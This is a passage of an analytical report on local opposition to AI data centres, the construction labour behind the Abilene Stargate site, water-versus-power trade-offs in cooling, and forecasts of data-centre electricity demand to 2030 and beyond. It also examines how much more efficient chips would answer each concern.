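A Kansas measure instead places a ten-year ban on "high-impact" data centres, those using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). That limit is low for a site that cools by evaporating water. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* that 100 MW of computing cooled this way needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons of supply on a peak day, so 100,000 gallons would be enough for only 4 to 20 MW.

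A developer in Kansas could keep even a gigawatt site under the water limit by using a cooling system that evaporates no water. Such systems usually use more electricity, which the 25 MW caps restrict, so the two kinds of measure favour opposite cooling choices.

The industry's one win was a vote on procedure in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Residents rejected an extra review for industrial projects, including data centres.

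### How many projects this has stopped

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. The total includes delayed projects, which may still open, although it is often cited as a count of blocked projects alone. A company that loses one site can also build in another state, so the $130 billion does not measure how much computing will go unbuilt.

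Tom's Hardware gives a much smaller number, reporting that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 GW, while 38 GW should come online by 2027. The two counts probably measure different things, since a town can defeat a project without passing a ban, and many towns pass bans before anyone applies. The November votes came too late to affect either count.

Courts have settled little so far. In Trenton, Ohio, residents collected 336 valid signatures to add a ban on data centres to the city's charter, but the council refused to certify the amendment for the November ballot. The state's Supreme Court ordered a special-election vote (Court News Ohio, *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*, 2026). The ruling concerned the residents' right to a vote and left open whether such a ban is lawful.

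Davis Wright Tremaine expects questions about New York's order too, including whether a governor can suspend permits this way and whether developers have "vested rights", which let a project go ahead despite a later rule if it already has its approvals or has spent a lot of money. The National Law Review says state law protects such projects in many cases.

The same article reports early signs that existing data centres are becoming more valuable because new ones are harder to build. That raises the return on putting better chips into them.

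### The two sides in their own terms

The industry argues that data centres bring jobs, tax revenue and investment. A flyer published by the Wyoming Legislature (2026) says that building a very large data centre brings hundreds of construction jobs and a billion dollars of investment. It says that the site, once open, supports hundreds of full-time jobs with average salaries above $100,000 and pays property taxes that allow tax relief for homeowners. It also says that many new sites use less water than a local restaurant, school or golf course.

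Hochul's Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, accused her of "saying no to the fastest-growing industry in the world" and warned that the pause could end up costing New Yorkers. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting* (2026) similarly argues that the order could push investment into other states.

Building contractors have the strongest claim here, because construction jobs are real and local. The claim about permanent jobs is weaker. Hope Knight, who runs New York's economic development agency, said in a statement that data centres "are not major local job generators" (CNA, *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers*). AMRO put the number of permanent jobs at a typical site in Malaysia at 30 to 50.

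Opponents talk first about electricity bills. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mother Jones that bills and data centres came up at almost every door he knocked on. He also said companies choose poor and mostly Black communities for their sites. Many of these campaigners want a say in whether a site gets built, as well as protection from its pollution.

At a meeting in Syracuse in November, state senator Rachel May called data centres giant, loud and "obnoxious". She said they make the world's richest men richer while creating a technology that "we cannot control" and that is likely to put millions out of work, according to WRVO's *Speakers discuss AI data centers, battery-storage systems at Syracuse event* (2026).

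### Which objections better chips would answer

Whether efficiency helps depends on what the company does with the gain. The table compares a company that keeps its planned megawatts and does more computing with one that keeps its planned computing and builds half the megawatts:

| Objection | What it mostly depends on | Same megawatts, twice the computing | Same computing, half the megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
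| Electricity bills | Demand at the grid's peak, and who pays for new lines and plants | No change | Less pressure |
| Water | Heat to remove, climate and type of cooling | No change, unless the chips can run on warmer water | About half |
| Noise | Fans and generators | No change | Less |
| Air pollution | On-site turbines and backup generators | No change | Less |
| Land | Size of the buildings, substations and cooling yards | Perhaps a smaller building | Smaller site |
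| Distrust of AI | What AI does, and who controls it | Worse, if anything | No change |

A more efficient model has the same effect as a more efficient chip. Companies with customers waiting will mostly choose the third column, and then residents gain almost nothing.

More efficient chips may not satisfy local opponents of data centres. The Town Board of East Fishkill, in New York's Hudson Valley, passed a three-year moratorium in June after residents learned of a proposed 1 GW data centre. WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026) reports that residents worried about electricity costs, farmland and an aquifer that had run dry before. If chips twice as efficient had cut the proposal to 500 MW, it would still have been ten times the state's 50 MW threshold. Reaching the threshold would require chips 20 times as efficient, which would take about nine years at Epoch AI's trend of 40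 per cent a year.

Efficiency reduces the number of sites a company needs. If it planned ten 100 MW sites and its chips became twice as efficient, it could do the same computing with five. Five towns would avoid a proposal, but the other five would face the same 100 MW one as before, and their residents would not benefit from the reduction elsewhere.

The argument about bills depends on who pays for the grid. Tucson Electric Power says in *How a Data Center Helps Energy Affordability* that a data centre in its area will save other customers more than $1 billion over ten years. The utility sizes its grid for the hottest summer hours and has spare capacity the rest of the time, so a customer that buys power around the clock helps pay for that grid. But unless that customer cuts back in the hottest hours, as the Phoenix cluster did, it adds to demand then, and the utility has to add capacity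 if supply is already tight. The savings also depend on the data centre buying a lot of electricity, so efficient chips that lowered its consumption would shrink them.

New York is trying to answer this objection with money. Hochul wants data centres to bring their own power or pay extra for it, and the state advises towns to ask developers for at least $1 million in community investment per megawatt. Efficient chips would reduce that payment for a given amount of computing. The incentive to use them is small, though, because a single payment of $1 million would cover only about six weeks of running a megawatt, which Epoch AI estimates costs $8.5 million a year.

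### Water against power

Cooling has two stages. Air or liquid first carries heat away from the servers, usually in a closed loop that loses little water. The building then releases that heat outdoors, and this stage uses most of the water. Evaporating water can cool the loop below the temperature of the outside air. Dry coolers, which work like a car's radiator, cannot, so on hot days they often need chillers as well, which use a lot of electricity.

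Mark Monroe, a former principal engineer at Microsoft, expects the move to closed-loop and waterless cooling to raise PUE from a best-in-class 1.08 to 1.35–1.40, according to the blog Awesome Capital's (2026) summary of his interview with Goldman Sachs. A site with 100 MW of computing equipment would then draw 135 to 140 MW instead of 108. If its connection were limited to 108 MW, it could run only 77 to 80 MW of that equipment.

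Other evidence suggests a smaller penalty. Han and colleagues compare two sites that one company runs in Nevada, and find that the mostly waterless one has a yearly PUE 6.4 to 10.2 per cent higher than the one that relies on evaporation. ASHRAE, the society of heating and cooling engineers, says that liquid-cooled sites can reach about 1.10, and that warm-water cooling without chillers can bring water use close to zero in many climates. For 100 MW of computing, these figures give:

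| Cooling | PUE | Site power |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporative, best in class (Monroe) | 1.08 | 108 MW |
| Liquid-cooled site (ASHRAE) | about 1.10 | about 110 MW |
| Mostly waterless, if the Nevada gap applies to a PUE of 1.08 | 1.15–1.19 | 115–119 MW |
| Closed-loop and waterless (Monroe) | 1.35–1.40 | 135–140 MW |

The type of site explains part of the gap. Monroe expects companies that rent space to many customers to keep using chillers, because they have to cool whatever machines those customers bring. According to Han and colleagues, a company that fills a hall with its own liquid-cooled AI servers can run the cooling loop at around 40°C, compared with 29°C for air-cooled servers. Outside air is cooler than 40°C nearly all the time in most places, so dry coolers can do more of the cooling. Newer chips help with a local objection here because they tolerate warm water, not because they do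 more work per watt.

Yearly averages also hide the days that matter most to utilities. Han and colleagues cite company figures showing that evaporative systems use 10 to 35 per cent less electricity than dry ones at the summer peak, when the power grid is most strained. But local water systems are strained then too, and a data centre often uses six times as much water on its busiest day as on an average day. The flyer's comparison with a restaurant or golf course may therefore hold over a year but not during a heatwave.

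Small towns have little spare water capacity for data centres. American water systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had an average of 0.84 million gallons a day of spare treatment capacity in the latest national survey, from 2006. A site with 100 MW of computing could need 0.6 to 3 times that amount. A 1 GW data centre in Lebanon, Indiana, may not be able to run at full capacity until 2031, when it is due to receive its full supply of 8 million gallons a day, although its owner says it will use no water for most of the year.

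Axios' *Amazon touts water savings amid data center pushback* (2026) reports Amazon and Google's argument that cooling with water can be the most efficient option overall on the hottest days. Cost estimates from Han and colleagues give this some support. They put the water capacity for 100 MW of computing at $12.5 million to $62.5 million, and estimate that it would avoid 30 MW of peak power capacity, which would cost $37 million to $71 million in new generators, not counting transmission lines. But a town can run out of water whatever the price, and residents who object to both the water use and the power use have no reason to accept the cheaper one.

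On Monroe's figures, waterless cooling raises the electricity used per task by 25 to 30 per cent. Chips improving by 40 per cent a year would offset that increase in eight or nine months, but the town would still have a site drawing 135 to 140 MW.

### A site that changed its cooling

No American data centre seems to have won or lost a permit over its energy efficiency. The nearest case is Project Blue, a large complex near Tucson, Arizona. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, wanted the city to annex its 290 acres and supply water for cooling. The city would supply drinking-quality water at first, and later treated wastewater through an 18-mile pipeline that Beale would pay for. In August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against the plan.

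Beale then replaced evaporative cooling with a closed-loop, air-cooled system that needs no city water, This Is Tucson reports. It already had the right to buy the land from the county, so it could continue without the city. Beale did not ask the utility for more power, and said that "less energy is made available for computing, as more energy is reallocated towards cooling".

The refusal therefore saved water but no electricity, and the site will do less computing with the same power. Beale also lost Amazon, which had planned to run the complex. Three sources told the Arizona Daily Star that Amazon left because its operations were not compatible with air cooling, and that Beale was negotiating with Meta instead.

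Under California's September law, the governor can certify a data centre for faster handling of environmental lawsuits if it meets a list of conditions. It must pay the full cost of its grid connection, cause no net increase in fossil fuel use, and use recycled water with water-efficient or waterless cooling. It must also have enough zero-carbon storage to run at full power for four hours, which would let it stay off the grid during a typical evening peak. A site with 100 MW of computing would need about 430 MWh of storage at a PUE of 1.08 and up to 560 MWh at 1.40, so an operator whose waterless cooling raises its PUE also has to buy more batteries.

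## Abilene, Texas: electricians, pipefitters and the pace of building

The first site of Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre programme of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank, is outside Abilene in West Texas. The city issued permits quickly and forgave 85 per cent of the site's property tax, so the pace of building depended mostly on equipment, power and workers.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a report of April, puts the planned capacity at 1.2 GW, including cooling. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated in November, counts eight buildings with 103 MW of computing equipment each and dates their opening from satellite images, filings and company statements:

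| Date | Buildings running | Computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| End of May 2024 | None (land clearing begins) | 0 |
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW |
| November 2026 | 8 (estimated) | 824 MW |

Oracle, which owns the chips, confirmed the sixth building in September. Epoch AI inferred the last two from the pace of the earlier ones.

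A building can look finished in satellite images before it can operate, since much of the electricians' and pipefitters' work happens indoors. The April report first gave 0.6 GW as operating, because buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above in late March. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), Epoch AI cut the figure to 0.3 GW after a post by Oracle implied that only the first two buildings were running. It now estimates that buildings 3 and 4 opened in late May, about two months after they looked finished.

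### Who built it and what they earned

The developer, Crusoe, had just over 1,000 construction workers on site in January 2025. By June 2026 there were as many as 9,000, and workers had put in nearly 20 million hours, according to *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* (Souders, 2026), a post by an Oracle executive. Over two years, those hours equal about 4,800 people working 40 hours a week, or 3,200 working 60.

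The electrical contractor Rosendin had about 1,800 craft workers in Abilene at its peak. Its president, Justin Tinoco, says in Bernstein's (2026) *Crusoe Energy’s West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration* that the company's West Texas crews came from 37 states. Another Stargate site, in New Mexico, also uses workers from other states. Oracle (2026) counts more than 2,700 workers there, of whom nearly 700 live in New Mexico.

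Other workers came from local firms. Scotty Wristen, who runs an electrical business in Abilene, told The Texas Tribune that he could afford $20 an hour, while the data centres offered $35 plus overtime and a daily living allowance. He lost five employees. Under30CEO's *Construction Labor Shortage Deepens as Data Centers Outbid Locals*, which retells a CNBC report from November, cites an Abilene electrician who said the sites pay at least three times what he can.

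Long weeks can explain the difference between those accounts. An electrician at the site described 60-hour weeks in *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs*, a *TIME* investigation by Chow (2026). With time and a half after 40 hours, a 60-hour week at $35 an hour pays $2,450, about three times the $800 for 40 hours at $20.

Thousands of new arrivals also needed housing. The average rent in Abilene is almost $2,600 a month, up nearly 50 per cent in a year, according to Zillow figures in Texas Public Radio's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (2026). That is three quarters of the pre-tax pay of someone working full time at $20 an hour. The data centre is not the only cause, because Abilene, with three universities and an air force base, was already short of housing. One homebuilder says his houses now take two months longer to finish because his electrical subcontractor has lost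 staff, so the project has slowed homebuilding as well as increasing demand.

The hurry may also have contributed to injuries. Chow found three accidents in 2025 that broke workers' legs, and after one of them a subcontractor told federal investigators that its employees "were in a rush". Oracle says that the site's rate of recorded incidents is about 2.5 times lower than the industry's, but declined to give *TIME* the underlying data.

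### Worker-hours per megawatt

CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* assumes that each megawatt of new data-centre capacity takes 5 person-years of on-site work, or about 10,000 hours. Abilene's 20 million hours come to about 16,700 per megawatt across the full 1.2 GW, or 24,300 per megawatt if only the 824 MW of computing equipment is counted. The final figures will be higher, since crews were still fitting out four of the buildings in July. Some of the hours may have gone on the site's gas plant, which CSIS would count separately, but Oracle gives no breakdown.

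CSIS assumed a round figure of 5 person-years and used official statistics only to divide it among trades. It allots electricians 1,800 hours per megawatt, which also looks low for Abilene. For 1.2 GW, that comes to 2.2 million hours, which Rosendin's crew at its peak size could have worked in 30 weeks of 40 hours. The company started in July 2024 and was still there in June 2026. This is a rough check, because the crew was smaller for much of that time and not all of its members were electricians.

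Building the power supply takes many of the same workers. CSIS assumes 6 person-years per megawatt for power plants and 0.05 for transmission lines. A 1 GW data centre and a new plant to power it would therefore take about 11,000 person-years, more than half of them for the plant. If more efficient chips make that gigawatt unnecessary, they save the labour for both. A flexible data centre that fits into the grid's spare capacity, which the Phoenix trial tried to show was possible, saves only the labour for the plant.

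Despite the small figure for transmission, 59 per cent of utility employers reported difficulty hiring line workers in 2024, according to a government-commissioned survey cited by EnergyNow (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts job growth of 9.8 per cent in utilities by 2035, the fastest of any sector, partly because of AI's demand for power.

### How many electricians there are

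The United States had about 821,000 electricians in 2025, according to official figures in El Cronista's *US Needs More Electricians to Keep Its Construction Projects Going*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects that number to grow 9 per cent by 2035, with 72,700 openings a year. That growth adds only about 7,400 electricians a year. The other 65,000 or so openings come from people who retire or change occupation.

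Most electricians serve an apprenticeship of four or five years, with about 2,000 hours of paid work each year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. CSIS thinks teachers are the scarcest input, since an electrician with data-centre experience can earn $80,000 to $120,000 in the field but often only $50,000 to $70,000 as an instructor. Technology companies are paying for shorter courses, which can supply helpers but not licensed electricians. One backed by Meta began in Houston in November, with plans to teach groups of about 20 people for five weeks, according to BIC Magazine's *Powering the digital future*.

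Published estimates of the shortage measure different things:

| Who | Estimate | How they got it |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, a think tank | 63,000 to 140,000 extra skilled workers by 2030 | Models AI investment under three historical patterns, then multiplies megawatts by person-years |
| Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group | 349,000 net new construction workers needed in 2026 | Estimates demand across all construction, not just data centres |
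| Associated General Contractors, a trade group | 81 per cent of firms with openings for electricians struggle to fill them | Surveys contractors |

CSIS's low figure is based on a boom like the dot-com one, with investment peaking in 2025, and its high figure is based on growth like the spread of electricity, with about 50 GW of new power by 2030. If Abilene's hours are typical, CSIS's figures for all three of its cases are too low.

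### What better chips do for the workforce

Vantage, another developer, is building a 2 GW Stargate campus just across the county line from Abilene. Epoch AI expects it to hold as much computing power as 4.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 1.0 million at Abilene. If each megawatt takes the same number of worker-hours to build at both sites, the new campus will need 1.7 times the labour and provide about four times the computing power, or 2.5 times as much per worker-hour. The 4.2 million figure is a projection based on Epoch AI's trend for chip efficiency. Even if it is right, the area will need more electricians than before.

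The same thing happens nationally if worker-hours follow megawatts, since the power needed for new chips grows about 1.8-fold a year even with a yearly 1.4-fold gain in work per watt. Suppose American builders complete 10 GW this year and their output keeps pace with that growth. At CSIS's rates they would need:

| Year | Capacity built | Workers in all trades | Electricians | Electricians for the same computing if chips had not improved |
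|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 GW | 50,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 2 | 18 GW | 90,000 | 16,000 | 23,000 |
| 3 | 32 GW | 160,000 | 29,000 | 56,000 |

Better chips halve the number of electricians needed in the third year, but that number is still three times the first year's. The 7,000 extra electricians needed in the second year alone would take up nearly all the growth that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects in the occupation. To keep the workforce the same size, builders would have to cut labour hours per megawatt by 44 per cent every year.

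The largest sites are growing faster still. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months and the record for computing every seven. Record power therefore grows 2.3-fold a year and record computing 3.3-fold, so computing per megawatt rises 1.4-fold a year. Computing per worker-hour rises at the same rate if worker-hours grow in proportion to power.

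Efficiency gains save the most labour when they require no construction. Switching to a more efficient model takes no electrical work, and new chips can reuse much of the switchgear and pipework in a hall that already has liquid cooling.

### Denser racks change the work

When a megawatt feeds about four Rubin racks instead of 100 older ones, electricians make fewer connections, but each one carries far more current, and a fault can destroy much more expensive equipment. Crews still have to install the same transformers, switchgear and chillers upstream.

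Liquid cooling moves work from ventilation crews to pipefitters, who weld and test the loops that carry coolant to each rack. CSIS expects electricians and pipefitters to need training beyond a standard apprenticeship, because a cooling loop's pumps and controls depend on the electrical system. Few instructors have worked on this equipment.

S&P Global expects new halls to use direct-current wiring, which requires different skills. Direct current is harder for a breaker to interrupt because it doesn't drop to zero many times a second, as alternating current does, which helps put out an arc. Electricians therefore need different breakers and safety procedures. The cables contain less copper, which should make them quicker to install, but it is unclear how many hours this would save.

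CSIS estimates that an AI data centre takes 1,800 electrician-hours per megawatt, compared with 200 to 400 for an ordinary office building, and attributes the gap to dense racks, backup circuits and links with the cooling system. It does not compare dense data centres with older ones, so its figures don't show whether denser racks raise or lower the labour per megawatt.

### Moving the work to a factory

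Rosendin made 60 per cent of Abilene's electrical infrastructure through a subsidiary that builds power equipment in modules. Workers assemble and wire the modules indoors, and the crew on site only places and connects them. Bernstein writes that this "dramatically reduced labor needs on site" but gives no number of hours. An executive at the contractor Gray says in BIC Magazine's *Ben Burgett on solving data center power supply chain and labor challenges* that builders who don't reduce the work on site are "just not going to deliver on time". Rosendin and Gray both sell this kind of construction, and neither has published a before-and-after count of hours.

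Modules save less labour than they remove from the site, because factory workers still have to do the work. If modules take over 60 per cent of the 1,800 electrician-hours per megawatt and a factory needs half as long for the same work, the site needs 720 hours and the factory 540. The total of 1,260 hours is 30 per cent less than before. If demand for megawatts grows 1.8-fold a year, it would cancel out that saving in about seven months. Abilene's 20 million hours already reflect any saving from modules.

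Modules do help with location, because factory workers can live at home, in this case near Dallas, instead of renting rooms in Abilene.

Better organisation may also have saved time. Crusoe hired three main contractors directly instead of putting the trades under a general contractor, and had equipment on site before the electricians needed it. Tinoco says this made the project three or four times faster than others. But he is a contractor describing his own job, and a project can finish sooner by using more workers without using fewer hours of labour.

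### A shortage, or a matter of pay, place and timing?

*The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists shortages of skilled labour, scarce equipment and local opposition among the threats to even high-profile projects. In the Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), 58 per cent of contractors who reported on the effects of data centres said the centres had increased competition for skilled workers. In the whole survey, 42 per cent said a lack of workers had delayed projects, making it the most commonly cited cause of delay.

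But the same survey has signs of a weaker market. 37 per cent of firms had cut their staff by at least 5 per cent in the past year, compared with 34 per cent that had expanded by as much, and 55 per cent had seen a project other than a data centre cancelled, postponed or scaled back. The association also lobbies for public training funds, which gives it a reason to stress the shortage.

National pay data do not suggest a severe shortage of electricians up to May 2025. Their median annual wage rose from $62,350 in May 2024 to $63,190 a year later, or 1.3 per cent. If employers across the country had been unable to find electricians, they would probably have bid wages up faster. Average hourly pay in construction rose more quickly, by 4.8 per cent in the year to April 2026, but that figure covers all trades.

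Data centre construction pays about 32 per cent more than other construction projects, roughly $40 an hour instead of $30, according to figures from the recruitment platform Skillit in Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch*. Developers can easily afford this. At $40 an hour, Abilene's 20 million hours of labour would cost $800 million, less than 3 per cent of the $31.2 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the site. Doubling everyone's wages would cost about as much as owning and running the finished site for six weeks, at Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 million a year per megawatt. Paying double would therefore be worthwhile if it let a developer finish more than six weeks sooner.

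So a rich company can nearly always staff its own site, and the shortage falls on those it outbids, such as Wristen and his customers. Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) describes the shortage as concentrated in regional hubs such as Virginia and Texas, and forecasts that data centres will make up only 4.5 per cent of American construction in 2030. Electricians can move, and Texas has made it easier by accepting licences from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas. But their moving does not add to the number of electricians nationally, and other regions are building at the same time.

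Labour shortages also do not seem to stop projects outright. The Week's *Data centers* attributes the troubles of four projects to a blocked gas pipeline in New Mexico, an environmental review of two Google sites in Finland and slow permits for Microsoft in Michigan. Delays from a lack of workers are harder to see, since a site that opens three months late rarely makes the news.

The strongest argument for a real shortage, made by CSIS, is that higher pay can attract an electrician from another state within weeks, but training a new one takes at least four years. The argument holds if building keeps growing, and contractors and apprentices have to bet on that now. An apprentice who starts this winter will qualify in 2030 or 2031, long after Abilene's crews have moved on, and nobody knows how many sites will need electricians then. Better chips add to the risk, because if demand for computing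 slows while efficiency keeps improving, the need for new megawatts could fall quickly.

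## Forecasts to 2030 and beyond: how much efficiency they assume

None of the main forecasts shows data centres needing less electricity in 2030 than they do now. The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 17 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and AI-focused ones 50 per cent more. In its central projection, the Base Case, the total rises from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 950 TWh in 2030, which would be 3 per cent of the world's electricity that year.

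That projection already includes large efficiency gains. To keep the total at 485 TWh, companies would have to halve again the electricity they use for the same services, saving about 460 TWh in 2030. In the IEA's own high-efficiency case, they save 77 TWh.

### Why the central projection barely moved

The IEA's projection for 2030 was almost the same in April 2026 as in April 2025, although investment surged in between. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects them to spend 75 per cent more in 2026. It kept its projection because suppliers cannot turn that money into running data centres any faster.

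The newest shortage is in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packed next to AI chips. Leading AI chips came with less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte takes three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and a new factory takes around two years to start producing. Analysts cited by the IEA think memory makers can supply enough for at most 25 GW of AI servers a year until the end of 2027. The Base Case has companies adding about 20 GW a year by 2030, leaving little room to go faster.

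Transformers and gas turbines still take a long time to deliver. Money is also a limit, because the IEA's projection implies $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030, more than the companies can pay for without borrowing. The IEA's Lift-Off Case, which assumes faster adoption of AI and fewer bottlenecks, reaches 1,008 TWh in 2030, only 7 per cent above the Base Case. By 2035, when suppliers have had time to expand, the gap is 37 per cent.

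A chip shortage also weakens the effect of efficiency on electricity use. If customers buy and run every chip that suppliers can make, chips that do more work per watt give them more computing for the same electricity. The whole industry is then like a power-limited site, with a rebound close to 100 per cent until the shortage ends.

### Three methods and three American totals

Three organisations publish the forecasts for the United States that Mytton treats as the core references. All three agree on recent use but differ widely on 2030:

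| | Starting point | 2024 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues (Berkeley Lab) | Forecast shipments of servers and AI chips to the US | 192 TWh | 649 TWh (range 521–843) |
| IEA | Forecast shipments worldwide, divided among regions | 183 TWh | 426 TWh |
| EPRI | Data centres under construction or planned | 177–192 TWh | 380–790 TWh |

Smith and colleagues multiply the number of machines by the power each one draws, as the *Science* paper on 2010–2018 did. The IEA uses much the same method for the whole world, then feeds the result into its model of energy supply.

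EPRI counts building projects instead. Its low scenario assumes that developers finish most of the sites now under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. In its high scenario, they finish all of both groups and 30 per cent of the projects in early planning, according to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026). Across these scenarios, data centres would use 9 to 17 per cent of American electricity. In *Powering Intelligence*, EPRI's summary of the study, Blanford, Wilson and colleagues include cryptocurrency mining in their totals, but Smith and colleagues leave it out.

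Cryptocurrency also explains much of the disagreement about world totals. S&P Global estimates 788 TWh for 2025, about 60 per cent more than the IEA. Our World in Data attributes 150 to 200 TWh of S&P Global's total to mining and the rest of the gap mostly to differences in method.

The IEA and Berkeley Lab use similar methods, yet Berkeley Lab's American total for 2030 is 52 per cent higher. About a fifth to a quarter of the gap arises because Berkeley Lab expects less efficient buildings, with an average PUE of 1.36 against the IEA's 1.23. The rest comes from how much equipment each expects companies to install. Berkeley Lab assumes, for lack of better data, that every custom AI chip made for companies such as Google and Amazon goes to the United States. When it cuts all AI chip shipments by 15 per cent, its total falls to 578 TWh.

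### Where efficiency enters the forecasts

All three forecasts start from machines or buildings, and the companies ordering them already expect chips to improve, so subtracting the gains from better chips would count them twice. Applying 40 per cent a year of hardware progress to Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh, for example, would leave 86 TWh in 2030, less than half of what American data centres used in 2024.

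Smith and colleagues use forecasts from the research firm IDC rather than estimating how much AI work people will want. IDC counts future high-end chips as equivalents of Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, based on how much silicon they contain. Power use rises with the amount of silicon, so a Rubin chip that does twice the work on the same power uses as much electricity in the forecast as the chip it replaces. Its efficiency would lower the forecast electricity use only if customers ordered fewer chips because of it.

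One of their scenarios raises the average utilisation of AI servers that answer requests from 20 to 30 per cent in 2030, and the power of idle AI servers from 20 to 30 per cent of the maximum. Total electricity use rises to 782 TWh, a fifth more than in the main estimate. Busier servers normally save electricity, but this model, unlike one based on demand, fixes the number of servers, so they do more work and draw more power.

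That scenario needs no extra grid capacity, because the machines are the same. Smith and colleagues calculate that, under their main estimate, data centres would need about 148 GW of grid connections in 2030, assuming they draw on average half of what their connections allow. If operators used their connections more fully, they could run the same equipment with less grid capacity, even if they saved no electricity.

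The forecasts directly include efficiency gains inside the building. Smith and colleagues expect the average American PUE to fall from 1.45 in 2024 to 1.36 in 2030, which would save about 43 TWh in 2030 on the computing equipment they project. Cutting their forecast of total electricity use by a further few per cent for better cooling would count the same gain twice.

A breakthrough in efficiency could still lower the totals, but slowly. Tom Wilson of EPRI said in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* that a much more efficient server would have to "scale up really rapidly" to affect demand much before 2028. Companies have already ordered many of the machines they will install by then.

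### What the IEA's high-efficiency case saves

The IEA's High Efficiency Case, created in 2025, assumes the same demand for AI and other digital services as its Base Case but faster progress in software, hardware and buildings. *Energy demand from AI* put data-centre electricity use in this case at about 970 TWh in 2035, more than 15 per cent below the Base Case. The April 2026 report calls the case "largely unchanged", but the figure for 2035 is now 1,013 TWh and the savings start somewhat later.

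Even in this case, data centres use 79 per cent more electricity in 2030 than in 2025. The IEA's tables show where the savings come from:

| TWh | 2025 | 2030 Base | 2030 High Efficiency | 2035 Base | 2035 High Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large cloud sites | 200 | 378 | 390 | 466 | 480 |
| Rented space and smaller cloud providers | 170 | 355 | 371 | 492 | 495 |
| Companies' own data centres | 115 | 213 | 107 | 234 | 37 |
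| Total | 485 | 945 | 868 | 1,193 | 1,013 |

The entire net saving comes from companies' own data centres, which use 197 TWh less in 2035 than in the Base Case. The other two groups use slightly more. This nearly completes the migration away from such sites that kept electricity use flat in the 2010s. About half of the 2035 saving is in cooling and other overhead, which are much higher in small sites.

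The IEA also assumes better models, smaller models and more computing on users' own devices. Gains from these could be hidden in the table, since large sites may save electricity on their existing work while taking on work from the sites that close. Some of the saving may also be electricity use that moves from data centres to phones and office computers.

The High Efficiency Case holds demand constant, so it includes no extra rebound. If cheaper computing increased use enough to cancel half of the saving, the 180 TWh saved in 2035 would shrink to 90 TWh. The IEA says in the same report that efficiency gains are "fuelling broader adoption of AI services", so it expects some rebound in practice.

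In the IEA's 2025 Headwinds Case, electricity use levelled off at around 700 TWh. Companies adopted AI more slowly, and local bottlenecks and tight supply held back construction. The stock of equipment stopped growing after 2030, and more efficient machines offset the effect of running them harder. The new version reaches 833 TWh in 2030 and 942 TWh in 2035. The IEA describes this case too as largely unchanged, but its 2035 figure is about a third higher, and none of the four cases now levels off by 2035.

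### When would demand level off?

Kim and colleagues start from demand for AI computing, so efficiency gains can be subtracted. They added AI computing to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), a simulation of the economy and energy system that finds the prices at which supply meets demand. In the model, AI computing competes with factories and homes for electricity, and demand for AI computing grows with national income. They assume that a 1 per cent rise in income raises this demand by 2.5 per cent, more than the 1.6 to 2.0 per cent they take from studies of comparable services. They also doubled the published estimate of energy per operation for 2023 so that the results would match observed electricity use.

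Their baseline has American AI data centres using about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, when they would use roughly 10 per cent of national electricity. It assumes that energy per operation stays fixed. The 2030 figure nearly equals the IEA's 426 TWh, but the IEA's figure covers all data centres and allows for better chips, so the match does not confirm either forecast.

Two other cases add efficiency gains. In the Slow case, chip performance rises by 180 per cent a decade, about 11 per cent a year. In the Rapid case, performance doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, about 34 per cent a year, and then stops improving. Total energy levels off when

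growth in computing = growth in computing per kilowatt-hour

In the baseline, electricity use doubles between 2030 and 2050. With energy per operation fixed, computing also doubles, growing by only about 3.5 per cent a year. Efficiency gains at the same rate would therefore keep electricity use level over those two decades. Kim and colleagues find that demand outgrows efficiency in the Slow case if demand responds moderately more strongly to income, and in the Rapid case only if it responds very strongly.

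They call electricity use in the Rapid case "implausibly low" and treat the case as a stress test to find where efficiency gains would outpace demand. But the assumed efficiency gain of 34 per cent a year is in line with the 30 to 40 per cent that the IEA reports for leading chips over the past decade. The demand assumption is less plausible, because demand in the model grows far more slowly than sales of AI computing power, which are rising 2.5-fold a year.

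### Does the model include rebound?

The model assumes that demand responds to price with an elasticity of 0.7. Kim and colleagues also tried 0.2 and 1.2, which hardly changed electricity use. But they kept energy per operation fixed in those tests, so the results do not show how customers would respond if efficiency gains made computing cheaper.

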